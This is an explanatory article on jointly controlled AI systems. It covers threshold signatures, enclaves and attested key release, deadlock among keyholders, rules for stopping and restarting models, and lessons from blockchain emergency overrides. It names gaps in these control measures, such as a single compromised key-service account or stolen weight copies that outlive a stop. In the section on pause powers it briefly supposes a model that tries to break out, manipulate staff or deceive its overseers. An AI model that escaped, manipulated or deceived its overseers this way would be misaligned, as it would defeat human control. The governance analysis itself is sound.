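# Emergency override and deadlock in jointly controlled AI systems

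## What is a jointly controlled AI system, and how does it reach deadlock?

In a jointly controlled AI system, certain actions need the approval of several independent parties, which may be companies, regulators, auditors or states. These actions might include starting a large training run, loading a finished model onto new machines, altering the model or copying it to another site. In an ordinary AI company, a few administrators can do all of this on their own authority. Joint control prevents this by using cryptography and secure hardware to withhold something the action requires, usually a decryption key, until enough of the parties have approved.

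Researchers in AI governance have proposed joint control mainly for very capable models, which one company or government acting alone could use to do great harm. The drawback is that a small group of parties can halt the system. Deadlock occurs when someone needs to take an action but cannot get the required approvals. Engineers have built very few of these control mechanisms for AI so far, and most practical experience of deadlock comes from other fields, such as blockchains.

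### Signatures and shared keys

A keyholder is a party whose cryptographic key counts towards an approval. Keyholders approve an action by signing it digitally. Each has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message (say, "load version 12 on this cluster") to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key. If someone changes a single character of the message, the check fails. A successful check shows that somebody used the private key, but not whether it was the owner or a thief, or whether the owner acted willingly.

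The simplest way to get joint approval is to collect separate signatures and count them. A threshold rule, written k-of-n, lets any k of the n keyholders authorise an action.

Secret sharing addresses a different problem, how to store a secret so that no single person has it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. To share the secret 7 among three people, someone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and find the 7. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, since a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of k people, the method uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, because it takes k points to determine one. A 4-of-5 split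 therefore needs a cubic. Real systems do the same arithmetic with very large whole numbers, modulo a prime.

In secret sharing, someone has to combine the shares to recover the secret, and that person can then use it again without asking the other keyholders. Threshold signatures avoid this problem because each keyholder computes a partial signature from a share of the signing key, and any k partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature. If the keyholders also generate their shares jointly, the full signing key never exists in one place.

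An encrypted model is harder to protect in this way. To run it, a computer must decrypt the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and hold them in memory in readable form. Joint control therefore requires a computer whose operator cannot read its memory.

### Enclaves, attestation and key release

Hardware makers sell enclaves, which are hardware-protected environments whose code and data the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes an enclave as an environment where debugging tools do not work and whose memory even the operating system cannot reach. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. The attestation contains measurements, which are short fingerprints computed from the program and from the software that started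 the machine, and which change if the code is altered.

Attested key release builds on this. The weights travel and rest in encrypted form, while a separate key service holds the key to them. The release then runs in four steps:

1. The enclave opens a secure channel to the key service.
2. It sends its attestation, which includes a fresh public key for this one exchange.
3. The service compares the measurements with those of the approved code.
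4. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key under the fresh public key, so that only this enclave can open it.

NVIDIA's guide *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* adds a protection against replay. The verifier first issues a random number and accepts only evidence bound to that number, so a recording of an earlier exchange won't work. The key is also withheld if the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is disabled.

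The design keeps a data-centre administrator from reading the weights, but NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists gaps. The design does not protect against physical attack, malicious code that the model's own provider put into the approved program, or a compromised administrator of the key service. The data-centre operator can still switch the machine off or refuse to start it.

The most serious of these gaps for joint control is the administrator's power over the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud company and, with one edit to the key policy, gains the right to decrypt the weights. The enclaves still work as designed, but a single account controls the model. A threshold on key release therefore adds little protection unless changes to the release policy need the same threshold. One remedy is to run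 the key service inside an enclave as well, though this leaves open who may upgrade that enclave's code.

### Five keyholders and a rule of 4-of-5

In a hypothetical case, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, runs in enclaves in a commercial data centre. Five parties hold keys: the company that developed the model, the cloud company that runs the data centre, the AI regulators of two countries, and an independent auditor. Four of the five must sign before the key service, which also runs in an enclave, releases the key to the model's weights, accepts a new version of the model, or changes its own policy.

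A blocking set is a group of keyholders large enough to prevent an action by withholding approval. If an action needs approval from k of n keyholders, it fails when fewer than k are left to approve it, so the smallest blocking set has n − k + 1 members. With five keyholders and a threshold of four, any two can block an action.

The size of the approving group and the size of the blocking set always add up to n + 1, which is six here. Raising the threshold by one makes it harder to push an illegitimate action through, but it also means one fewer keyholder is needed to block a legitimate one. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that each keyholder is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others.

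| Rule | Keyholders needed to approve | Keyholders needed to block | Chance that too few are in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 22.6% |

A war, a large network failure or a public holiday can make several keyholders unavailable at once, so it is optimistic to assume that their absences are independent. Some of these events are also emergencies, when approvals matter most.

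The five keyholders can reach deadlock by four routes.

Disagreement can cause deadlock. Suppose the developer proposes a fix for a dangerous flaw, but both regulators refuse to sign, saying it will make matters worse. That leaves three signatures, which are not enough. The regulators may be sincere, or they may be bargaining for something else in return.

Silence can cause deadlock even when nobody has objected. The auditor's office is closed, and the cloud company's signatory is busy with the outage that made the action necessary.

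A lost key can lead to deadlock. Suppose a system requires approval from four of its five keyholders, and the device that stores the only copy of the auditor's private key fails. The system still requires four approvals, but only four working keys remain, so each of the other keyholders now has a veto. They may not notice until the next vote. If a second key is lost, the deadlock is permanent unless there is a recovery procedure.

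**A coerced keyholder.** A government orders the developer to withhold its signature. One more absence or refusal completes the blocking set. (Coercion can also produce a signature that the keyholder would not have given, which is a danger of another kind, since it helps an action through.)

In all four cases the key service receives three valid signatures when it needs four, and the count does not show why it is one short. This is the main difficulty with any override, which is a way to permit an action without the approvals normally required. If the override is available whenever approvals are short, it bypasses deliberate refusals as well as dead devices.

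The cloud company has only one vote in five, but it controls the electricity. It can stop the model on its own machines at any time and keep it stopped there even if the other four parties all sign. Unless the encrypted weights can move to another data centre, the cloud company is in practice a blocking set by itself.

### From a shared start switch to rules on the chip

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes "multiparty control" of risky training runs, but calls the idea speculative and suggests that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. AI chips would begin a workload only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold the signing rights. The paper also considers dividing control through digital votes and vetoes. The basic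 scheme is n-of-n, meaning that every party must sign, so any one of them can block the workload.

Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that several authorised people must open together. In both cases a device enforces a division of authority, but the comparison is weaker for deadlock. The people who unlock a weapon serve one government, which can replace an absent or disobedient officer, whereas AI keyholders may be rival states with no common superior. Deadlock also leaves a weapon locked, which is its normal state, but a model in daily use may be doing work that people depend on and may need repair.

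Sastry and colleagues noted that requiring several signatures makes it harder for a lone actor to take a step with enormous consequences for everyone else, but also gives great power to each party that can veto. They added that keyholders must know enough about a training run to judge it, while the developer may regard the details as trade secrets. This could contribute to deadlock, because a keyholder who cannot see what a request involves has a good reason not to sign it.

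*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a hardware design called flexHEG, which places each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly documented chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can sign claims about what the AI chip has done and enforce rules about what it may do. An attempt to open the enclosure erases the secret keys inside and, in a stricter version, also destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The chip's owner, a quorum of states, or anyone in between could set the rules. One possible rule would require several states to approve any large new training run.

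The companion report on engineering, Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), would require a sufficient number of stakeholders named in advance to authorise any change of rules, possibly with different groups for different kinds of change. It also explains that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough to verify what chips did in the past, but a promise about future use needs a stricter enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Otherwise, an owner could openly break the lock and keep using the chip.

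How states would share this power is the subject of Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their basic configuration every approving state must sign each change of rules, and rules expire unless renewed. Unanimity guards against abuse. But a new restriction then has to wait for the approver least worried about the risk, and a larger group takes longer to agree, which is awkward when the technology moves fast. A k-of-n vote would be quicker, but it would let a coalition turn the rules against one country, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that mainly that country uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to bargain for enough votes to block changes alone. (They put that number at n − k, which is one too few. In the five-keyholder example n − k is one, and a single refusal still leaves four signatures.)

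Aarne and Petrie also discuss the opposite view, that the veto is desirable. If AI development could endanger everyone, one may think it should proceed only when all the major stakeholders consent, in which case a deadlock over a new training run means the system is working as intended. This is much easier to accept for research than for models already in service, so they suggest that the veto might cover only the chips used for research and development.

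### What exists today

Enclaves and attested key release are commercial products. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer enclaves in their clouds. NVIDIA's version is in its third generation, and according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* it can protect a whole rack of 72 AI chips as one unit. The same page names Dell Technologies and SpaceXAI as companies that use the technology to protect model weights on customers' premises. NVIDIA also publishes a blueprint for delivering fully encrypted frontier models to data centres that the customer controls.

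In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released an open standard for this kind of custody, the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE ran the key exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. The public demonstration is much weaker because it runs in one ordinary program on made-up evidence, and its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not the hardware. Pogorelec adds that a valid signature looks the same whether it came from the hardware or from an attacker who had extracted the hardware's key.

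These products serve a model's provider and its customer, and the provider normally writes the release policy alone. They also require trust in the chip maker. Outsiders cannot inspect most of NVIDIA's enclave technology for AI chips, according to the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. A company protecting its trade secrets may accept that, but a state that holds one of five keys and suspects the chip maker's home government may well not.

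Joint control itself is much further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale and put multiparty control of training runs on the lowest step, "speculative". Ansari found no prototype. The open questions on the list include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, and what should happen when a signatory does not respond. So the silent keyholder, perhaps the most ordinary route to deadlock, has no worked-out answer in these proposals. (One of Ansari's cautions is already out of date: the paper describes enclaves on AI chips as limited to a single chip, which the rack-sized product has overtaken. A frontier training run still spans hundreds or thousands of chips.)

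Petrie and Aarne estimate that, even with the industry's help, chips with FlexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work to displace older chips in frontier development. The five-keyholder example needs only existing enclaves and a key service that counts signatures, so the hardware is probably a smaller obstacle than getting the five parties to agree on what happens when two of them do not sign.

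### Safety, liveness and the default state

Computer scientists divide the properties they want from such a system into safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad happens, and liveness means that needed things happen. (This sense of safety is narrower than the one in "AI safety".) In the example, "nobody loads the weights with fewer than four approvals" is a safety property, and "an urgent repair gets installed" is a liveness property. Deadlock is a failure of liveness. The safety property may hold throughout a deadlock while a model with a known flaw keeps giving dangerous answers.

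A breach of safety happens at a definite moment, such as when someone loads the weights with only three approvals, but a failure of liveness does not, because the missing signature could still arrive. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how long a delay must last before it counts as a failure. The limit could be a month for a routine update, but it may be minutes for a model that is helping an intruder.

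Designers must also choose what the system does in the meantime. When an approval or a signal is missing, a fail-closed system stops by default, while a fail-open system continues. Commercial key release is fail-closed. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the workload must stop if the key service is down or key release is refused, and when a provider disables a model's key, decryption fails the next time the machine boots or the service starts.

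A model that is already running has its weights decrypted in protected memory, so a check at startup does not affect it. Suppose the key service requires signatures from four of five keyholders but checks them only at startup, and two keyholders disappear while a faulty model is running. The model keeps running, and nobody can install a repair. If a power failure then restarts the machines, the model stays off even when it is needed, because only three keyholders are left to sign.

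## Should running, stopping, correcting and restarting need the same approvals?

The five keyholders in the earlier example apply one rule, 4-of-5, to everything they decide together. But control of a model includes at least the powers to run it, stop it, correct it, and restart it after a stop. There is no obvious reason to give all four the same threshold, because mistakes have different consequences in each case. If the keyholders start a dangerous model, they may be unable to undo the harm, whereas a needless stop often only interrupts service for a few hours. A bad correction can put a hidden fault into a model that people trust, and a restart can bring back the fault that led to the stop.

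Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that for some AI systems serving a committee, a shutdown command should perhaps need the full consensus of the overseers, while for others every stakeholder might have the authority to order a shutdown alone. They did not say which systems belong in which group, but they did describe why rivals might want such a power. If two institutes each worry about the risks the other will take with a new technology, each might accept some control by the other over its own system in exchange for the same right.

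They compared this to a hiring committee, which usually rejects a candidate if one member is strongly opposed. The comparison works better for starting a system than for stopping one. Rejecting a candidate leaves the team as it was, but stopping a system takes away something people may already be using.

### Stopping by refusal and stopping by command

Keyholders can stop a system in two ways. The first is to refuse fresh approvals, if the system needs them to keep running. In that case, the threshold for running determines the threshold for stopping, because only a blocking set can withhold enough approvals to stop the system.

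Aarne and Petrie use this arithmetic to make stopping hard. They describe AI chips that run only with a signed operating licence, and suggest accepting a licence from any one of a set of major states. With five such states, the rule for running is 1-of-5, so a chip stops only if all five refuse to license it. This is meant to prevent any state, or any coalition short of the whole group, from abusing the system to switch off a rival's chips. But it also lets a state that shelters a reckless developer keep that developer's chips running by itself.

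Their basic rule requires unanimity to change what the chips may do, so a single state can keep a device on and can also keep the rules as they are. This would work poorly in an emergency in which one state disagrees with the rest.

The other way to stop a system is with a signed order to halt. Designers can choose any threshold for this order, but they have to settle what happens when keyholders issue contradictory orders. If running takes four of five signatures and stopping takes one, four keyholders can sign "run" while the fifth signs "stop", and both orders are valid. A cautious designer would give the stop order priority, but someone then has to decide how long that priority lasts.

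### Nine founders and a kill switch

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project in which stopping the model would be easier than running it. The note is a work in progress, and he expects many of its specifics to be wrong. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Nine founding states would build it together: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part. Decryption would need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so six would have to agree and any four could block it.

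The data centres would have kill switches that "leadership from all founding members have access to". This could mean that any of the nine leaders can press the switch alone, or that all nine take part in some joint procedure. MacAskill includes the switches in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI. A switch that needed American consent would be useless for that, which suggests a low threshold, but a rule requiring three of the nine leaders would also work.

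In a footnote, the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, concedes that the United States might not accept the switches and offers a milder variant, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the AI chips and can destroy its own share at any time. One founder can clearly act alone here, but only against its own share, and nobody can restart a destroyed chip.

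Another footnote suggests Shamir's secret sharing for the weights, but this would protect them only until six founders first combined their shares. After that, the switches would be the main check unless an enclave kept the weights out of reach, and half of the computing capacity would be on American soil. MacAskill does not explain how a foreign leader would operate a switch inside a building that the American government had seized.

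Correction has its own approval rule. Fundamental changes to the document that sets out how the model should behave are major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Votes depend on investment, and the United States has 52% of them, so no major correction can pass without its support. The other founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, because each founder counts once for decryption.

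The proposal has no rule for restarting after someone uses a kill switch. If a restart counts as deployment, which is a major decision, four founders or the United States alone can prevent it. If it is treated like most other decisions, it needs only a simple majority of votes. The United States has that majority by itself, so it could undo any other founder's stop the same day.

### What a cheap stop solves

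Letting one party, or very few, order a stop removes the worst feature of deadlock in the five-keyholder example, where a faulty model keeps running because two keyholders have vanished. If any one keyholder can order a stop, each of the remaining three can halt the model without first finding the missing parties, replacing a lost key or persuading a doubter. The cloud company already has this power because it controls the electricity, and the rule would extend it to the other four.

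Someone still has to carry out an order to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a single AGI project run by the US government, with data centres cut off from outside networks for security. This isolation rules out a remote shutdown device. The President could order a halt to training without anyone else's approval, but the order would have to go through a designated person inside the project.

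Hastings-Woodhouse would give the same power to the most junior technical staff, who may be the first to notice that a model in training is trying to break out or manipulate people. Any of them could ask a designated colleague to halt the training run, and the colleague would have to comply. The colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would justify the halt in a report within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the project's board.

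The proposal is based on factory practice. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord that stops the line, and many construction and manufacturing firms authorise workers to refuse dangerous work. These precedents show that organisations can function when work is very easy to stop, but in those firms a manager can quickly decide to restart. Five keyholders from different companies and countries have no such manager. Halting a training run also causes little disruption for outsiders, who don't depend on a model that is still in training.

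A stop that is easy to trigger is also easy for a saboteur to misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions an alternative in which staff can only request a pause and a risk team must quickly review the request. This may be too slow if an AI system could get out of control quickly. Experts disagree about how quickly that could happen, and Hastings-Woodhouse regards giving everyone immediate authority to pause as the more cautious choice.

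### What a cheap stop leaves unsolved

Other people may depend on the system. Critch and Krueger warn that stakeholders who share control might stop it so often that it becomes useless, especially if they disagree about whether it is working properly. A malicious party could also threaten a shutdown to gain leverage. They would therefore give the power to shut the system down only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and make it revocable if there are signs of abuse. More generally, they see a case against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

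If the other four keyholders can revoke the auditor's power to stop the model without the auditor's consent, they can do so just before they load a version that the auditor would have stopped. If they need that consent, they can't remove an auditor who abuses the power.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that, to protect users from being cut off, chips might always permit certain workloads that particular authorities had once approved, such as ordinary use of a model that tests had shown to be safe. Because the approval would be irrevocable, nobody could use the chips to stop a hospital from running its approved model, even after discovering a serious flaw in it.

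Stopping a faulty model gives keyholders time to examine a patch and collect signatures, but it doesn't fix the fault. If two keyholders are gone, the patch is as hard to approve as it was before. Stopping is clearly worthwhile when the model is helping an intruder, but its benefit is doubtful when the model runs something essential and the fault is small.

A stop command works only on machines that carry it out, so copies elsewhere may keep running. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to compromise just one device to take a powerful model outside the controlled system. If a thief already has a copy, the stop cuts off legitimate users but leaves the thief's copy running.

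### Who may restart?

Suppose any one of the five keyholders can stop the model, but restarting it requires four signatures. If the auditor stops it and refuses to sign the restart, all four of the others must sign. One more refusal, or one broken device, keeps the model off. Two keyholders could previously only block changes to a running model, but now they can turn it off indefinitely.

The last column of the table shows the chance that the remaining four can't restart the model even though none of them objects, assuming the same 5% chance of absence as before.

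| Restart rule | Allies the stopping party needs to keep the model off | Chance that too few of the other four are in reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 3 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 4-of-5 | 1 | 18.5% |
| 5-of-5 | 0 | 100% |

Under the 4-of-5 rule, absence alone blocks the restart almost 20% of the time, compared with 2.3% for an ordinary approval that all five are willing to sign. These figures also assume that the auditor acts only once. If the auditor can stop the model again straight after each restart, the auditor alone has a lasting veto under every rule in the table. A stop that is easy to trigger therefore needs a limit on how often it can be repeated, as well as a restart rule.

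ZKsync, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses one such limit. Its security council can freeze the network in an emergency. According to ZK Nation, which publishes the network's governance rules, three council members can impose a twelve-hour freeze and six can impose a seven-day freeze, and anyone may unfreeze the network when a freeze runs out. During a freeze, the only change anyone can make is an emergency upgrade, which needs the approval of the council, the ZKsync Foundation and a group called the Guardians. Once the council has used both kinds of freeze, it cannot freeze the network again until an emergency upgrade has passed.

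Ending a long freeze early is also a separate power. ZKsync's proposal ZIP-15 would shrink the council from twelve members to eight. It lists thresholds of four members to approve an upgrade, six to impose a long freeze and six to lift one. Three members could therefore block an early end to a freeze, but it would end after seven days anyway.

The expiry date prevents the council from keeping the network stopped forever. But if the three bodies can't agree on an upgrade within the week, the network can restart with its flaw intact, so an attacker only has to wait. A false alarm may also leave the council with no freezes when a real attack begins. For an AI system, automatic restart makes sense when the most likely abuse is a malicious stop. It is much harder to defend when the system was stopped because of evidence that the model was deceiving its overseers, since the model will be unchanged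 when the stop expires.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design combines both approaches. Senior staff must approve a longer pause, which suggests that training resumes if they don't. But the technical team must first convince the board that resuming is safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority of the board. If the senior staff don't extend the pause and the board doesn't end it, the proposal leaves unclear whether training resumes by default. In a project with one chain of command, somebody would probably settle this when it came up, but independent keyholders would need to write the default down beforehand.

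### A working split: Sui and Cetus

In May 2025 the operators of the Sui blockchain used one rule to stop a theft and another to decide what to do with the money. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The operators of Sui's computers, called validators, have voting power in proportion to their stake, the coins that holders have pledged to them. Kichidis, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues at Mysten Labs, Sui's developer, explain that a transaction needs approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake. Validators with more than one third can therefore block it, which makes them a blocking set measured by stake instead of by the number of validators.

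An attacker used a programming flaw to take about 223 million dollars from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. According to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*, Cetus disabled its main trading pools within 30 minutes. Within an hour and 20 minutes of the attack, Sui's validators began to refuse transactions from the attacker's addresses. Once validators with more than 33% of the stake were refusing them, 162 million dollars could no longer move. The attacker had already moved roughly 60 million to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not block it.

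Blockworks reports that the validators carried out the freeze by updating a configuration file, in coordination with the Sui Foundation, without a vote or a change to the protocol. The freeze needed no special emergency power because a minority large enough to block transactions agreed to block the same ones. Critics objected that validators could do the same to anyone, not only a thief.

The validators could freeze the money by refusing to process the thief's transactions, but they couldn't return it, because a transfer normally needs the owner's signature and the thief had the keys. Cetus therefore asked them to approve a protocol upgrade that would allow the money to be returned. According to Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025), more than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, the yes votes had to outweigh the no votes, and the foundation's own stake did not count.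 Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The Defiant reports that the vote was planned to last a week but ended after two days, on 29 May, with less than 1% against.

If barely half of the stake had taken part, the vote could have passed with the support of a little over a quarter of the stake, less than the third needed for the freeze. But the transactions that moved the money, like any others, still needed more than two thirds of the stake to execute, so a narrow win might not have been enough to move it.

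The upgrade only let one specified address act in place of the attacker's two addresses, for one pre-specified transaction each. The money went to a wallet that needs four of six signatures. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec hold two keys each. Cetus was to propose payments and OtterSec to check them against the published plan, while the foundation would sign only if the others could not. No organisation can move or block the money alone, but any two can move it together. This protects against a missing signatory, but also lets Cetus and the foundation bypass the auditor.

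The vote did not cover restarting the exchange. Cetus repaired the faulty code, then had Sui's security team and outside auditors recheck it before reopening the pools.

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) treat Sui as a hybrid case and recommend its division more widely, with small, fast groups containing damage and slower votes deciding on recovery. They also describe a different approach to correction at the finance service StakeWise. In November 2025, after a separate theft, its seven-party emergency group destroyed stolen tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements, recovering 20.7 million dollars. The group already had this power, whereas Sui's validators created theirs for two transactions. StakeWise's team then started a vote to give the power up.

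The same division of powers could work for AI, but correcting a model is harder and can be more urgent. Sui's validators could take days to vote because frozen coins do no harm, whereas people who rely on a stopped model may suffer for every hour it is off. The validators could also easily judge what they were authorising, which was two transfers out of two known addresses. Keyholders who have to approve a patched model are given billions of changed numbers and someone's assurance that the fault is gone.

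## What does a faster override gain, and what does it cost?

A faster override gives an incident less time to do damage. In return, someone has to hold the power to act quickly at all times, including the years in which nothing goes wrong, and that person may abuse the power or lose the key to a thief. Elem and Talmon put both sides into one formula, which they wrote for blockchains:

Expected cost = standing cost + chance of an incident × (response time × damage rate + disruption)

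The standing cost is the harm the power does even if nobody ever uses it. In a blockchain this is mostly lost trust, because users know that somebody could interfere with their money. The chance of an incident covers a fixed period, such as a year. Response time multiplied by damage rate gives the harm done before the override takes effect. Disruption is the harm the override does to people not involved in the incident. If several kinds of incident are possible, the designer calculates the part after the plus sign for each kind and adds the results.

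### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures and arbitrary units, that there is a 10% chance of an incident and that using the override causes 2 units of disruption. The designer can let a single signer or a council use the override, or require a full vote of everyone concerned.

| Who holds the override | Standing cost | Response time (hours) | Expected cost at a damage rate of 0.1 per hour | At 10 per hour | At 100 per hour |
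|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single signer | 5 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Council | 2 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 3.45 | 14.7 |
| Full vote | 0.5 | 72 | 1.4 | 72.7 | 720.7 |

When damage accumulates at 10 per hour, for example, the council's expected cost is 2 + 0.1 × (1.25 × 10 + 2) = 3.45, the lowest of the three. The single signer acts three quarters of an hour sooner, but its standing cost is 3 higher. With a 10% chance of an incident, its expected cost is lower than the council's only if damage exceeds 40 per hour. The full vote has the lowest expected cost when damage accumulates very slowly, below about 0.2 per hour.

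The formula lets damage grow without limit, but real incidents usually have a maximum loss. If that maximum is 50 and damage grows at 100 per hour, the full loss occurs in half an hour, just as the single signer acts, so all three arrangements suffer it. Their costs become 10.2, 7.2 and 5.7, and the full vote now has the lowest cost because acting faster does not reduce the damage. With this limit, the council has the lowest cost when damage grows at between about 0.2 and 28 per hour, and the single signer never does. A quick override is therefore most useful when damage grows too fast to wait for a full vote but slowly enough for a person to intervene.

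Two of the terms need rethinking for AI. Elem and Talmon estimate the standing cost from a blockchain's market value, a discount for concentrated power, and public opinion. They had software score 271 forum and Twitter posts about emergency interventions from −1 (hostile) to 1 (supportive). The average over ten groups of posts was 0.028, close to neutral. Under their formula, complete public approval would reduce the standing cost to zero. But a thief can still steal a popular keyholder's key, so the opinion score measures acceptance better than danger. They concede that standing cost and disruption are aids to thinking, and that a designer can't estimate either with much confidence. An AI model has no coin price, so its standing cost would probably be the chance that someone abuses the override multiplied by the harm they could do.

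Elem and Talmon also count disruption only once, however long a stop lasts, arguing that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. This is hard to accept for a model that people rely on every hour. If users lose 2 for each hour the model is stopped, and a restart needs a 72-hour vote, the disruption comes to 144. At a 10% chance of an incident, that adds 14.4 to the expected cost, more than the whole cost of the council or the single signer at 10 per hour. A quick stop can therefore do more harm than it prevents if the restart is slow.

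### Evidence from blockchain incidents

Elem and Talmon classify overrides by who can trigger them and how much they affect. An override can be triggered by a "signer set" (a fixed group of keyholders), a "delegated body" (a council with limited emergency powers, usually with a written mandate and a duty to report), or a "governance process" (a vote or some other broad agreement). It can affect a whole network, one asset, one application, one feature of an application, or particular accounts. For AI, the equivalent range might run from shutting down every copy of a model to blocking one user.

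A signer set may need one signature or several. The five keyholders in the running example would count as a signer set, or as a delegated body if they had a mandate and reporting duties. Joint control is therefore not necessarily slow, and the figures for signer sets do not describe individuals acting alone.

The dataset covers 705 incidents between 2016 and 2026. In 601 of them, Elem and Talmon judged that an emergency mechanism could in principle have helped, and in 130 somebody used one. They then selected 52 cases in which they could verify the timing, the scope, the outcome and who acted.

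| Who triggered the override | Verified cases | Time to containment | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | About 60–90 minutes (median) | 54.4% |
| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The last column does not show that slower methods work better, because votes and signers tend to handle different situations. The figure for votes is a simple average of five percentages, mostly from recoveries made after the danger had passed. Elem and Talmon record 73% success for Sui, which is roughly the share of the stolen money that validators had frozen before the vote. On Gnosis Chain, too, a freeze had contained the funds before the community agreed to recover them. Signers tend to handle attacks that are still under way. Elem and Talmon also chose the 52 cases for the quality of their records, so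 the sample may leave out poorly documented failures.

They describe the delegated body as the "sweet spot" between speed and trust. That may be right, but nine cases are weak evidence. The difference in speed is easier to believe, since votes usually include waiting periods. When thieves took 50 million dollars from the finance service Radiant Capital in October 2024, its council paused the service on every affected network in just under two hours.

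Even these times understate the full delay, because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert. In the 2022 theft of 625 million dollars from the Ronin network, nobody noticed for six days, and no choice of signers would have shortened that delay.

A quick response can also fail to stop what it was meant to stop. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze a suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, but 78.5% of the money was still lost. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker used signed permissions to let a different address move the funds. An order that stops a model from answering users might similarly leave its background agents running.

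Narrow overrides did at least as well as broad ones in this sample. Overrides aimed at an account or a feature took a median of 90 minutes and contained 43.5% of the loss on average. Those that stopped an application or a network took 114 minutes and contained 40.4%. If this carries over to AI, keyholders would often do better to cut off one tool or one group of users than to shut down the model, provided they know where the problem is.

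Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses that an override could have addressed. (Elem and Talmon say a statistical test confirms that the losses follow a power law, but the very low p-value they report would normally be evidence against that fit. The losses are concentrated whether or not the fit holds.) An override is therefore worth having mainly because of a few enormous thefts, and its performance in routine cases may be a poor guide to how it would perform in one of those.

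### Nine days at Compound

In 2021 a programming error caused Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, to give away tens of millions of dollars while its community waited for permission to fix it. Compound rewards its users with its own coin, COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the software. According to BeInCrypto, a change requires two days of review, three days of voting, and a two-day timelock, an enforced delay between approving the change and carrying it out. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the company that built Compound set up this process to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to give up its own central role.

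The project's newsletter, Compound Digest, reports in *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) that an upgrade on 29 September let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Voters had approved the upgrade by 729,781 votes to none. Within hours of the error's discovery, a developer proposed switching the rewards off temporarily. Voters approved the proposal, but the developer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' software that relied on claiming COMP. A better fix took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty upgrade.

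Nobody could stop the payments in the meantime. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reports that Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, confirmed there were no administrator controls to do so. Users had claimed about 168,000 COMP by then, and Leshner put the worst case at 280,000. CoinMarketCap reports that he later raised his estimate to 490,000 COMP, or about 150 million dollars, and that users had taken 354,000 by 3 October.

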